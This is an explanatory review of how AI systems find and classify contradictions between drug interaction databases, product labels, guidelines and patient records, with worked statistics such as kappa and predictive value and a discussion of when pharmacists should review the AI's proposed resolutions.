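# Human review of discrepancies that AI finds between clinical information sources

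## Why clinical sources disagree and what a review system does about it

Clinicians who prescribe, dispense or check medicines rely on drug interaction databases, regulator-approved product labels, clinical guidelines and patient records. These sources often contradict one another. AI systems can now compare them and refer contradictions to a pharmacist or physician. The developers of such a system must decide whether it may suggest an answer and which cases an expert should review. Both decisions depend on what kinds of contradictions arise and why.

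Dabigatran prevents blood clots and atorvastatin lowers cholesterol, so a patient with heart disease can easily be prescribed both. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) compares how two subscription drug databases rate this combination. Micromedex lists it as a major interaction to avoid, while Lexicomp lists it as minor and advises no action. A prescriber who follows Micromedex would replace one of the drugs, and if Lexicomp is right, the patient loses a suitable drug for no benefit. A prescriber who follows Lexicomp would keep both, which exposes the patient to an avoidable risk if Micromedex is right.

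A discrepancy is a difference between two clinical sources that could change a patient's treatment. A difference in severity ratings is a poor guide to whether treatment would differ, as four pairs from Shareef and colleagues' comparison show. That comparison also covered the free website Drugs.com.

| Drug pair | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin and dabigatran | Major; avoid | Minor; no action | Minor; no action |
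| Amiodarone and clopidogrel | Major; avoid | Minor; no action | Moderate; monitor |
| Apixaban and celecoxib | Major; monitor | Moderate; monitor | Major; monitor |
| Apixaban and isoniazid/pyrazinamide/rifampicin | Major; avoid | Major; avoid | Major; monitor |

The databases rate the interaction between apixaban and celecoxib differently but recommend the same monitoring. All three give apixaban and the tuberculosis combination the same severity rating, but Drugs.com advises monitoring while the other two advise against using them together. Software that compared only severity ratings would flag the harmless difference in the first pair and miss the conflicting advice on the second.

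### Reference discrepancies and record discrepancies

The dabigatran case is a reference discrepancy, in which two reference sources (databases, labels or guidelines) disagree about the same drug or condition. In a record discrepancy, two records disagree about the same patient. For example, a pharmacy's list might show that a woman takes apixaban twice a day, while the hospital's admission list omits it and her evening dose is due in an hour.

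These need different handling. The apixaban question has a factual answer, which someone can usually get by asking the woman, her family or her pharmacy. It concerns only her, and it must be settled within minutes or hours, before the next dose. Hospitals call this kind of checking medication reconciliation, and developers also build AI tools for it.

To settle the dabigatran question, a pharmacist has to read and judge the studies behind both entries, which may take days; a phone call isn't enough. The answer can then be used for every later patient on the same two drugs, but any mistake in it will be repeated too. The answer also goes out of date when a source changes its entry, whereas the woman's apixaban question is resolved once somebody corrects her list.

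### How often interaction databases disagree

Researchers have measured discrepancies between clinical references mostly by comparing drug interaction databases. In *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (2022), Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues compared three entire databases: the British National Formulary (BNF), the Thesaurus of the French medicines agency, and Micromedex. They converted drug names to a common vocabulary, so that two salts of the same drug counted once, and pooled the entries into a list of 121,351 interacting pairs. Of those pairs, 78% appeared in only one database and 5.7% appeared in all three.

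Differences in scope explain part of the gap. Micromedex covered 1,967 ingredients, about twice as many as either of the other sources, which include only medicines licensed in their own country. Kontsioti and colleagues therefore repeated the count for the 690 ingredients that all three sources cover. That left 44,719 pairs, more than half of which still appeared in only one source.

When all three sources listed a pair, their ratings often differed. Of the 6,970 shared pairs, 82% had a critical rating in Micromedex, 52% in the Thesaurus and 43% in the BNF. About a quarter had a critical rating in all three.

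Counts like these can include matches that occur by chance, because two databases with random ratings would still match on some pairs. Kappa measures agreement and corrects for these chance matches.

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two databases each rate 80 of the same 100 pairs as serious and 20 as trivial. They would be expected to match on 68 pairs by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they match on 84, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement and values from 0.21 to 0.40 as fair. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles three or more.

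Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the ratings fall into one category. If each database rates 95 of the 100 pairs as serious and they match on 92, kappa is only 0.16. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.91 for the same ratings. A low kappa therefore needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence of major disagreement.

*Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) compared the interactions listed for six drugs that prevent clotting in three databases commonly used in Switzerland: Lexi-Interact (Lexicomp's interaction checker), Pharmavista and MediQ. Between July 2021 and January 2022, the databases listed 2,496 interactions, including some with foods and herbal products. All three listed 13.2% of these, while 63.8% appeared in only one. For the risk ratings, Fleiss' kappa was 0.131 and Gwet's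 AC1 was 0.324, so the uneven distribution of ratings explains some of the low kappa, but considerable disagreement remains.

Agreement was better for high-risk interactions, with a kappa of 0.398, than for moderate and low-risk ones, where it was about 0.05. Even so, of the 207 interactions with the four newer anticoagulants that at least one database rated high-risk, only 5.3% received that rating from all three.

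Antidepressants show much the same pattern. For *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) looked up six selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most common class of antidepressant, in five checkers during two weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, the checkers listed between 1,084 and 1,206 potentially interacting drugs for each SSRI. Between 12% and 20% of these drugs appeared in all five checkers, depending on the SSRI, and Gwet's AC1 for the listings ranged from 0.16 to 0.24. For sertraline, only six interactions had a severe rating in all five.

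Two studies that started from real prescriptions suggest that sources often disagree about drug combinations that doctors actually prescribe. Shareef and colleagues ran 130 outpatient prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates, each with at least one anticoagulant, through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. They found 1,143 distinct interacting pairs, of which 69.9% appeared in only one database and 9.36% in all three. For the 107 pairs that all three listed, agreement was low on severity (Fleiss' kappa 0.16) and even lower on management advice (0.06).

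The other is by the same Beijing group that compared the five checkers. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients*, screened 3,476 prescriptions with Micromedex and Lexi-Interact. They compared severity ratings for 32 drug pairs that both databases listed. The ratings matched for five pairs (kappa 0.034), and Micromedex gave the higher rating for the other 27. One patient was taking sertraline with the antifungal fluconazole, a pair that Micromedex lists as contraindicated and Lexi-Interact as minor.

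These five studies show that a system comparing databases will find many contradictions. None of the studies followed patients to find out whether a wrong or missing entry hurt anyone, so it is still unknown how many of those contradictions endanger patients.

### Where the disagreements come from

Databases have no common rule for what to include. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* (2015) notes that, without a standard definition of an interaction, curators weigh the severity and other features of the drugs and patients in their own way. Coumau and colleagues give the example of two vitamin K antagonists (the older anticoagulants), which nobody would sensibly prescribe together. MediQ lists such pairs as interactions, Pharmavista leaves them out as clinically implausible, and Lexi-Interact treats the overlap as a normal stage in switching from one to the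 other.

Limited evidence makes this worse because editors handle uncertainty differently. Many interactions arise when one drug blocks the liver enzymes that clear another, and published findings sometimes differ on how strongly a given drug blocks them. The heart drug dronedarone, taken with an anticoagulant, is rated high-risk in Pharmavista, moderate in Lexi-Interact and low-risk in MediQ. Pharmavista also tends to assign a severe rating as a precaution when the mechanism is uncertain. This policy is defensible, but a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell whether it reflects a known severe risk or a precaution.

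Audience also affects what a source lists. In *Discordance in Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts for Antidotes*, Yaowaluk, Tangpanithandee and colleagues (2025) attribute the website WebMD's longer list of interactions to the fact that it serves the general public, while Micromedex serves professionals. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial publishers may include too much because an omission could expose them to a lawsuit.

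Severity scales also measure different things under similar names. In the BNF, "severe" means that the outcome is a life-threatening event or permanent harm. Micromedex's "major" is much broader because it also includes interactions that need medical intervention to prevent serious harm. Lexi-Interact's letters stand for actions, from X (avoid the combination) through D (consider changing therapy), C (monitor) and B (no action needed) to A (no known interaction).

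Researchers have to translate between these scales to compare sources, and they do it differently. Coumau and colleagues count Lexi-Interact's D as moderate, while Xu and colleagues (2026) count it as major. Some of the measured disagreement therefore comes from the translation. The 27 one-way mismatches in the Beijing data look like a difference between two scales at least as much as separate disagreements about pharmacology. In *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, Hecker, Frahm and colleagues (2022) found an even wider gap. Stockley's, a British reference, rated 264 of its 706 interactions as severe, while MediQ rated 10 of its 1,161 as severe. An expert who understands both scales could write one rule for such a gap and spare colleagues hundreds of individual reviews.

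Warnings about whole drug classes also cause discrepancies. The French Thesaurus states many interactions for a whole class, such as beta blockers, although the body can handle drugs in the same class quite differently. Software that applies the class warning to every member will contradict any database that rates the drugs individually.

Some contradictions arise because a source is out of date. In the 2019 edition of the Thesaurus, the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller tramadol had the lowest of four ratings, while the BNF rated the pair as severe and Micromedex as major. Paroxetine blocks the enzyme that turns tramadol into its active form, and the two together raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity. The 2020 edition raised the pair to "not recommended". A system that still used the 2019 edition would keep sending pharmacists a discrepancy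 that the French agency had already addressed.

Product labels differ between countries too. Garbe and Andersohn, cited in *Discrepancies in listed adverse drug reactions in pharmaceutical product information* (2014), checked whether contraindications added to American labels were also added to German ones. Fewer than half had been added in full. *A comparison of the labeling of antineoplastic and supportive medicines* (2025) scored the safety sections of cancer drug labels in three countries. Japan's labels scored highest on contraindications and interactions, and American labels on adverse reactions and pregnancy. *Harmonization of summaries of product characteristics (SmPCs)* (2021) found discrepancies even among German labels for the same active substance, but could not determine which were real differences between products and which were errors, such as a missed update.

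Finally, a source may not list an interaction that another source does, which can happen for several reasons. *Deciphering the Intricate Interplay in the Framework of Antibiotic-Drug Interactions* (2024) checked Medscape for 169 interactions of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin that Drugs.com rated as major. Medscape rated 58 of them as moderate, showed no interaction for another 55, and did not include the other drug for a further 20. In those 20 cases Medscape has no rating to compare, so a system that read the gap as "safe" would report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

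### What a review system does

A review system takes a contradiction through five steps.

1. Find. The software compares sources and raises a flag, a notice that a discrepancy exists. The flag makes no claim about which source is right.
2. Propose. The AI may add a proposed resolution, its own suggested answer. Designers can leave this step out.
3. Route. A rule decides which cases reach a person, which person, and by when.
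4. Adjudicate. An expert decides which source to follow, if any, and records the reason.
5. Monitor. The team checks what the system missed and what it flagged for no good reason, and reopens old decisions when a source changes.

For atorvastatin and dabigatran, the software would flag the conflict between "avoid" and "no action" and show both entries with their dates. It might also propose an answer with supporting evidence. Since the question affects many patients, the routing rule could send it to a pharmacist who specialises in drug information, with a deadline of a few days. If a patient was already taking both drugs, the rule could also send a separate, faster notice to the ward. The pharmacist might accept either database's advice, or reject both and write local advice, for instance to avoid the pair only in patients with poor kidney function. If Micromedex later changed its entry,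 the software would reopen the case for review.

In their 2026 study, Xu and colleagues used a small version of the adjudication step. Two pharmacists classified each interaction independently, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

In supportive use, the AI informs a decision that a qualified person makes, while in substitutive use the AI's answer takes effect without a person deciding. This distinction is harder to maintain in a working hospital. If a pharmacist accepts every proposal without reading it, a supportive system has become substitutive. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, makes this more likely. Routing can have the same effect. If a rule drops a flag as unimportant, the software has settled that case without anyone seeing it.

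Yet sending everything to a person can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings pay less attention to all of them. In their 2025 comparison, Xu and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians disregarded or overrode between 49% and 96% of interaction alerts.

### Measuring whether the flags are any good

Three other numbers measure how well a system finds discrepancies. Suppose it compares 1,000 pairs of entries, and 50 of those pairs contain a real discrepancy.

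Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the system flags. A system that flags 40 of 50 real problems has a sensitivity of 80%.

Specificity is the share of sound comparisons that the AI does not flag. If it leaves 912 of 950 sound comparisons unflagged, its specificity is 96%, and the other 38 are false flags.

Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are real problems. The pharmacist in this example receives 78 flags, of which 40 are real, so the value is 51%. For the reviewer, this is the most important measure, and it depends heavily on how common real discrepancies are. If the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, checks 1,000 comparisons that contain only five real discrepancies, it flags four of the five plus about 40 sound cases, and the positive predictive value drops to 9%. A developer who tests on a set with many discrepancies can therefore truthfully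 report good results for a system that will exhaust its reviewers with false flags in ordinary use.

Calculating any of the three numbers also requires knowing which discrepancies are real, and for drug interactions no independent answer key exists. Coumau and colleagues name the lack of a gold standard as a limit of their own study. In practice, a panel of experts provides the answers, and experts disagree too. A development team therefore needs the kappa between its pharmacists before it can interpret the system's sensitivity. If two pharmacists working separately on the same cases reach a kappa of only 0.4, many of the system's apparent errors will be cases on which the pharmacists themselves disagree.

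## Finding and classifying the discrepancies

Software has to make the statements in two clinical sources comparable before it can check them for discrepancies. One source may list a drug by its brand name and another by its ingredient. One may rate how severe an interaction is while another states only what to do about it, and a guideline may apply only to patients whose kidneys work poorly. A mistake at this stage can produce a false flag or hide a real discrepancy.

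### Making two statements comparable

The software first gives each drug one code across all sources, so that it can recognise the brand name Temodar and the ingredient temozolomide as the same drug. RxNorm, a public American vocabulary, supplies the drug codes, and SNOMED CT supplies codes for diagnoses.

A wrong drug code can create a false discrepancy or hide a real one. Micromedex and Lexicomp advise against taking apixaban with the tuberculosis combination of isoniazid, pyrazinamide and rifampicin, while Drugs.com advises monitoring. Rifampicin is the main problem because it speeds up the removal of apixaban from the body. If the software files Micromedex's entry under isoniazid, the first ingredient in the name, it compares "avoid" with whatever Lexicomp lists for apixaban and isoniazid alone, which may be nothing. It then flags a disagreement between two databases that agree. If it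 misfiles the Drugs.com entry instead, it doesn't compare the advice to monitor with Micromedex's "avoid", and the pharmacist isn't alerted to a real discrepancy.

Failures to map drug names can outnumber real differences between sources. Jiang, Ni and colleagues compared 27,552 mentions of drugs in clinic notes with the same patients' coded medication histories (*Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History*, 2026). When they matched the two through public drug vocabularies under strict rules, 41% of the mentions had no counterpart. Of 100 such cases annotated in an earlier version of the data, 80 were attributed to a failure to map the name in the note, and only 13 pointed to something missing from the coded history. The 80% shouldn't be taken as the rate to expect elsewhere, because the sample comes from one centre and the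 records don't show whether independent human reviewers made the annotations.

Matching the raw text gave the right drug label for 81% of mentions in the test notes. Tidying the text and adding a hand-made list of aliases raised this to 94%, whereas generic fuzzy matching reached 86% and public vocabulary synonyms alone reached 74%. Loosening the criteria for a match is riskier. When Jiang and colleagues also accepted drugs with the same ingredient or from the same broad category, and entries up to 30 days before or after the note, 90% of mentions had a counterpart. But a note about one cancer drug and a record of a different one in the same category would then count as agreement.

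Because severity scales differ between sources, it is safer to compare the action each source advises and record the severity rating in a separate field. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, used a fixed vocabulary of actions to compare Chinese guidelines. It includes "recommend", "consider", "caution", "avoid" and "contraindicate", with separate terms for stopping a drug or changing its dose. In that vocabulary, the Drugs.com advice on apixaban and the tuberculosis drugs becomes "caution" and the Micromedex advice stays "avoid". A vocabulary that merged these two terms would hide the discrepancy.

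Next, the software checks whether the statements concern the same patients and the same dose. A warning for people with kidney failure doesn't contradict general advice that the drug is safe, unless that advice was meant to cover them. Doses are easy to misread. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a woman who took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg ramipril tablet together because no single tablet supplies 3.75 mg. The AI system mistook the smaller tablet for a duplicate and recommended stopping it. For another patient, it recommended a 6 mg perindopril tablet, which doesn't exist. The system was reviewing prescriptions, but software that compares two medication lists could make the same mistake.

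The software compares the two statements only after that. Each discrepancy it flags should include the exact passage from each source, with the source's edition and date, so that the pharmacist can check whether the software read the passages correctly. For patient records, *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) attaches a code to every entry in the patient summary. The language model can cite that code to direct the reader to a particular diagnosis or prescription instead of the whole chart.

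### A working classification

Once the statements are comparable, the software can label how they differ. Three of the examples below come from Xie and Du's guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) measures kidney function, and a lower number means worse function.

| Kind of difference | Example | What to check |
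|---|---|---|
| One source silent | Drugs.com lists a major interaction with ciprofloxacin and Medscape shows none | Does the silent source cover both drugs? |
| Different severity | Apixaban and celecoxib: major in Micromedex, moderate in Lexicomp, "monitor" in both | Does the advice differ as well? |
| Different management advice | Apixaban and the tuberculosis combination: "avoid" in Micromedex, "monitor" in Drugs.com | How far apart are the two actions? |
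| Different population or dose | One rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for diabetes with reduced kidney function; another rules it out for patients with symptomatic low blood pressure | Can one patient meet both conditions? |
| Outdated version | An older guideline rules out SGLT2 inhibitors below an eGFR of 30; a newer one sets the limit at 20 or 25 | Does a newer edition exist? |
| Outright contradiction | For patients on dialysis, one rule continues the SGLT2 inhibitor and another stops it | Do the dates explain it? |

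A difference in severity alone isn't strictly a discrepancy, but the software needs the label to separate these cases from the discrepancies that matter.

One pair of statements can fit several rows, so the order of the checks matters. Software that checks for opposite advice before it checks dates will report many differences between old and new editions as direct contradictions. Xie and Du suspect that even the direct contradictions in their guidelines partly reflect different versions.

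### Fixed rules, language models and logic solvers

Fixed rules work well when both sources store their advice in coded fields. They run quickly, give the same answer every time, and let a developer trace any flag back to the rule that raised it. They work poorly on prose, where the same advice can be worded in many ways.

Many tools therefore combine rules with a language model. *Description and Validation of a Novel AI Tool, LabelComp* (Neyarapally, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built to compare old and new versions of a drug label. Rules extract the text, divide it into sections and sentences, and mark what changed. A small language model trained on drug labels then picks out side effects among the changes, with help from a standard list of medical terms. The list includes "ALL", for acute lymphocytic leukaemia, so a search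 that ignores capital letters also wrongly matches the word "all".

Reviewers checked LabelComp on 87 pairs of labels. The tool found 305 newly added side effects and missed one, which was in a table footnote. It also flagged 156 other terms, of which 75 were incomplete, 54 were not side effects, and 27 were side effects already in the old label. If only the newly added side effects count as correct, 66% of its flags were right. That figure rises to 88% if the incomplete terms and the side effects from the old label also count.

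The single miss may be an undercount, because the reviewers could see the tool's output while they searched for misses. But they could also read the full labels and consult an FDA database of safety changes, and a second check on 53 other drugs found no misses. LabelComp comes close to what a review system needs for spotting outdated versions. Two independent sources are harder for a program to compare because they rarely share sentences.

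Guidelines add a further difficulty because each recommendation applies only under certain conditions. Xie and Du studied 12 guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors from Chinese medical societies, including societies of specialists in diabetes, heart disease and kidney disease. A chain of language-model agents turned each recommendation into a rule of the form "if condition C holds, take action A". Z3, a logic solver, then compared the rules in pairs. Such a program can prove whether any set of values makes several conditions true at once.

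For two rules with conditions C₁ and C₂ and different actions on the same drug, the solver first checks whether any patient could meet both conditions. If none could, the rules never clash. Otherwise, it tests whether a patient could meet C₁ without C₂, and C₂ without C₁. The answers distinguish three cases.

- **Intrinsic conflict.** Neither is possible, so the rules cover exactly the same patients. The contradictory advice for people on dialysis is an example.
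- **Implication conflict.** Only one is possible, so one group lies inside the other. One rule advises avoiding the diabetes drug metformin below an eGFR of 45, and another contraindicates it below 30. No number is below 30 without also being below 45.
- **Local conflict.** Both are possible, so the groups overlap only in part. Some patients with diabetes and reduced kidney function also have symptomatic low blood pressure, but many don't.

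After a human expert had corrected the translated rules, the solver found 2,442 local conflicts, 115 implication conflicts and 37 intrinsic ones. Xie and Du's abstract gives the local share as 90.6%, but the share from these counts is 94%. The total greatly overstates how often the guidelines disagree. Doctors normally let a contraindication override a general recommendation, so few would see a contradiction in the low blood pressure example. The two metformin rules are also compatible, since one gives a stronger warning for worse kidney function. If a system sent every such pair to a pharmacist, the 37 intrinsic conflicts, which are direct clashes, would be hard to find.

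To see whether language models could do the job without a solver, Xie and Du built a test of 226 rule pairs, of which 97 conflicted, 69 repeated the same advice and 60 had no logical relation. Four models read the rules in a set-up modelled on retrieval, in which software fetches relevant passages and puts them in the model's prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 found about 8 of the 97 conflicts (8.2%) and GPT-5 about 18 (18.6%), with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max in between. The combined system found 87 (89.8%) without any human correction, and 83% of the conflicts it reported were real. The four models did much better on repeated advice, finding between 49% and 77% of the pairs.

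The solver's real advantage is probably smaller. The test pairs came from the combined system's output, which clinical experts then corrected, so the test may omit conflicts that the system missed entirely. The labels also follow the solver's definition of a conflict, so a model that sensibly judged the metformin rules to be compatible would be marked wrong. The four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

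The solver's logic is sound, but its results also depend on how accurately the language model translates the original text into rules. In an audit of 565 translated rules, 80% matched the text exactly. More than half of the faulty rules had lost their context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" might become a rule for everybody.

A newer model did far better at a narrower task. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare one claim with one document at a time and label the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim with at least one supporting and one contradicting document counted as a conflict. On 2,293 general, non-medical examples, the method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and traced 28 to faulty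 labels in the test data. These results suggest that the failures in the guideline study were due as much to the task and the older models as to the limits of language models in general, though they don't show how the method would perform on drug information.

Asking a model for a summary is a much weaker way to find conflicts. Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports from passages that contradicted one another. About half the claims in those reports conflicted with at least one of the passages, and detailed instructions to acknowledge disagreement made little difference. The measure is somewhat harsh, because a fair sentence such as "A reports one thing and B another" can count as two one-sided claims. Still, a developer who wants discrepancies should ask for them directly, one pair of statements at a time. Liu and colleagues note that labelling against all documents at once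 is faster but often less accurate, because models merge or overlook contradictory details.

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) found that small open models choosing between conflicting sources were generally more accurate when the correct source came last.

Pairwise checking is slow. One run of the *ConflictScore* test took about six hours, or nearly ten seconds per example. At that speed, the 121,351 interacting pairs pooled from three drug databases would take two weeks to check one at a time. It makes more sense to compare coded database entries with fixed rules and use language models only for labels and guidelines. A solver is worth using where the advice depends on thresholds or on several conditions at once.

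### Comparing records about the same patient

Discrepancies between records are common, and some are dangerous. Cornish and colleagues, cited in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), studied patients admitted to hospital who regularly took four or more medicines. More than half had at least one unintended difference between what they took at home and what the hospital ordered, and nearly 40% of those differences could have caused moderate to severe harm.

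AI research on medication reconciliation has mostly focused on compiling a patient's medication history, the step before lists are compared. Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 studies in *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*. All 94 addressed this step, typically by extracting drug names from notes or identifying pills in photographs. Only two also identified discrepancies between lists, and none resolved them. Nearly all tested a model on existing data, and just one studied how people used the tool.

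The review left out purely rule-based tools and its searches ended in June 2024, so these numbers don't show that automatic detection is rare. The review cites an earlier one by Marien and colleagues in which about half of the electronic reconciliation tools could detect discrepancies automatically. Conventional software has been doing the comparison for years. Machine learning can help most with lists that exist only as free text.

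Newer systems attempt the whole comparison between notes and coded records. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked 8,042 items from 105 hospital notes against the coded tables for the same patients. The items included test results and examination findings as well as drugs. The annotators marked 2,195 items (27%) as inconsistent with the tables.

Kwon and colleagues' system, EHR-Inspector, divides a note into segments, extracts the items, works out when each event happened, and searches the tables for evidence. Its best version, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 73% to 80% of the items correctly under lenient scoring, depending on the type of note. An earlier system using the same model classified 28% to 49% correctly.

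Those percentages cover consistent and inconsistent items together. A program that extracted every item and called all of them consistent would be right about 73% of the time without finding any discrepancies. The published scores therefore don't measure the system's sensitivity to real discrepancies, which is what a hospital would most want to know. With every model the team tried, the most common error was stopping the search before finding enough evidence. When the team removed the step that sets aside past history and future plans, precision on a smaller set of notes dropped from 72% to 63%, because the system began checking items that wouldn't be expected in the current tables.

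The format of the record also affects what a model finds. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), models with up to eight billion parameters reconciled medicines best from a narrative summary, while a model with 70 billion did best with the raw data file. Mean precision was higher than mean recall in all 20 combinations of model and format, which suggests that the models omitted medicines more often than they invented them. Reviewers notice an invented medicine more easily than an omitted one, which never appears on their screen.

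Sometimes a discrepancy arises because the record is incomplete. In the NHS evaluation, one false flag concerned a woman with type 1 diabetes whose general practice record listed no insulin. She must have been receiving it, probably through a pump, from a hospital service that the record didn't cover.

### Errors that every source shares

Comparing sources can expose an error only if at least one source doesn't contain it. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a conflict needs a document on each side. If a manufacturer's label omits an interaction and three databases rely on that label, all four sources agree and the software flags nothing. The databases' agreement also adds no evidence that the label is correct, because they only repeat it. Studies of how often databases disagree can't measure how common these shared errors are, because they also count only differences.

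Errors pass from one patient record to another in the same way. If a general practice lists the wrong dose and the hospital imports that list, the two records match even though both are wrong. Such errors may date from the original entry. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a manual review of radiation oncology records found that about 7.5% of the routinely entered data didn't match the reviewed values.

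Finding an error that the sources share takes information from outside them. For a patient's medicines, the obvious source is the patient. Long, Yuan and Poonawala (2016), in *An Observational Study to Evaluate the Usability and Intent to Adopt*, gave ten patients at a Texas clinic a tablet app that showed them their own medication lists. The patients changed 26 of the 92 entries, and every patient changed at least one. The study was tiny and recruited only people with at least five prescriptions, but comparing the clinic's list with an imported copy of it would have found none of those changes.

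Asking one patient cannot correct a drug database, so the outside information has to come from new studies, reports of side effects, and pharmacists who check a sample of the cases that the software did not flag. Until someone gathers that information, a screen with no flag should show the pharmacist which sources the software compared and that it found no difference between them, without implying that the combination is safe.

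## Letting the AI propose a resolution

After flagging a discrepancy, the AI can stop or help to resolve it. The table shows four levels of AI involvement, using the combination of atorvastatin and dabigatran as an example. Micromedex lists the combination as one to avoid, while Lexicomp lists it as needing no action.

| Level | What the AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only | Shows both entries with their dates | A pharmacist |
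| Flag with evidence summary | Also finds and summarises the studies behind each entry | A pharmacist |
| Flag with proposed resolution | Also suggests an answer, such as "avoid only if kidney function is poor" | A pharmacist |
| Automatic resolution | Picks an answer, which goes straight into the hospital's drug reference | The AI |

A flag with no proposed resolution is the easiest output to check, because the pharmacist only has to read two passages. It is usually enough for a record discrepancy. For example, if a pharmacy's list includes apixaban and the hospital's list doesn't, the AI can't tell from the documents whether the patient takes it, so any resolution it proposed would be a guess.

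For a reference discrepancy, an evidence summary can save a pharmacist some of the time needed to find and read studies. But the AI chooses which studies to include and how to rate their strength, so the summary isn't neutral.

A proposed resolution gives the pharmacist something definite to accept, amend or reject. It also produces useful data, because the team can later compare the AI's proposals with the pharmacists' decisions. However, the proposal could bias the pharmacist, depending partly on how the screen presents it.

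The main argument for automatic resolution is the number of cases. Kontsioti and colleagues' comparison of three databases contains about 95,000 interacting pairs that appear in only one of them. One pharmacist working full-time would need about nine years to review them at ten minutes each. Some discrepancies also need no clinical judgement. For example, if the software is still using the 2019 edition of the French Thesaurus, it can load a newer one.

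How far the AI should go depends mostly on how good its answers are. Few studies have tested that on contradictions between drug references.

### The antidote study

Doctors often have to give antidotes for poisonings and overdoses within minutes, to patients already taking several other drugs. Yaowaluk and colleagues checked 38 antidotes against 50 of the drugs most often prescribed to American outpatients, using Micromedex and WebMD on a single day in April 2025.

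Micromedex listed 100 interacting pairs and WebMD listed 118, for a total of 154 distinct pairs. WebMD listed more pairs but rated them as less serious. It gave 24 pairs one of its top two severity ratings, while Micromedex gave 71 pairs one of its top two. The databases agreed on severity less often than chance would predict (kappa = −0.126).

The team then gave 19 of the pairs to two AI models, OpenAI's o3 (through ChatGPT) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper describes all 19 as severe in both databases, although Micromedex rated two of them moderate. The team gave each model a file with the ratings and prompted it for one "consensus" severity per pair, with the mechanism and a justification.

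The databases disagreed on 12 of the 19 pairs. For all 12, both models chose the more severe rating, which was Micromedex's in nine cases and WebMD's in three. Yaowaluk and colleagues describe this as a conservative, safety-oriented tendency, but call it preliminary and say it needs further testing.

The experiment can't show that the models tend to favor the more severe rating, because the prompt instructed them to generally choose it unless there was a strong mechanistic argument for a lower one. A spreadsheet formula that picked the higher of the two ratings would have given the same answers for all 12 pairs.

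The choice of pairs was also narrow. In ten of the 12 disagreements, the models had to choose between the top two severity levels, and in the other two between the second and third. No pair was rated severe by one database and left out by the other, which is where an overcautious answer could do the most damage. Nine of the 12 involved the same antidote, methylene blue, and the same danger, serotonin syndrome, so the 12 pairs amount to about four separate questions.

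Only one answer departed from the instructions. The prompt said to keep any rating on which the two databases agreed, and both list methylene blue and cyproheptadine as contraindicated, but ChatGPT lowered the rating to major.

Nobody knows whether that was a mistake, because no expert checked the models' answers. The study also didn't test whether the models would give the same answers twice. The published justifications would be hard for a pharmacist to verify. One for methylene blue and dextroamphetamine mentions fatal reactions and an FDA requirement to leave 14 days between the drugs, but cites no document. Four of the antidepressants have identical justifications.

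Both models date from 2025. Newer ones may reason better about drug interactions, but repeating the study with the same prompt wouldn't show any improvement in that reasoning.

### Why the kappa is below zero

The study's negative kappa makes the databases look worse than they are. Micromedex lists 100 pairs and WebMD lists 118, with 154 distinct pairs in total, so the databases share 64 pairs (100 + 118 − 154). Another 36 are only in Micromedex and 54 are only in WebMD. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it uses only the published counts.

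The first comparison covers only whether each database lists a pair, not the severity it assigns. The databases agree on 64 of the 154 listed pairs, or 41.6%. Micromedex lists 65% of the 154 and WebMD lists 77%, so by chance they would both list about 49.8% and both omit about 8.2%, for an expected agreement of 58.0%.

κ = (0.416 − 0.580) / (1 − 0.580) = −0.39

The paper gives the same value, −0.390, for its "not found" category, which confirms that the team counted only pairs that at least one database lists. But 38 antidotes and 50 common drugs make 1,900 possible pairs, and both databases omit about 1,746 of them. If those pairs count as agreement, observed agreement rises to 95.3% and expected agreement to 89.2%.

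κ = (0.953 − 0.892) / (1 − 0.892) = 0.56

That is moderate agreement by the usual convention. The figure of 1,900 is approximate because three of the 19 severe pairs combine two antidotes. Including every possible pair of antidotes changes the kappa only to 0.57.

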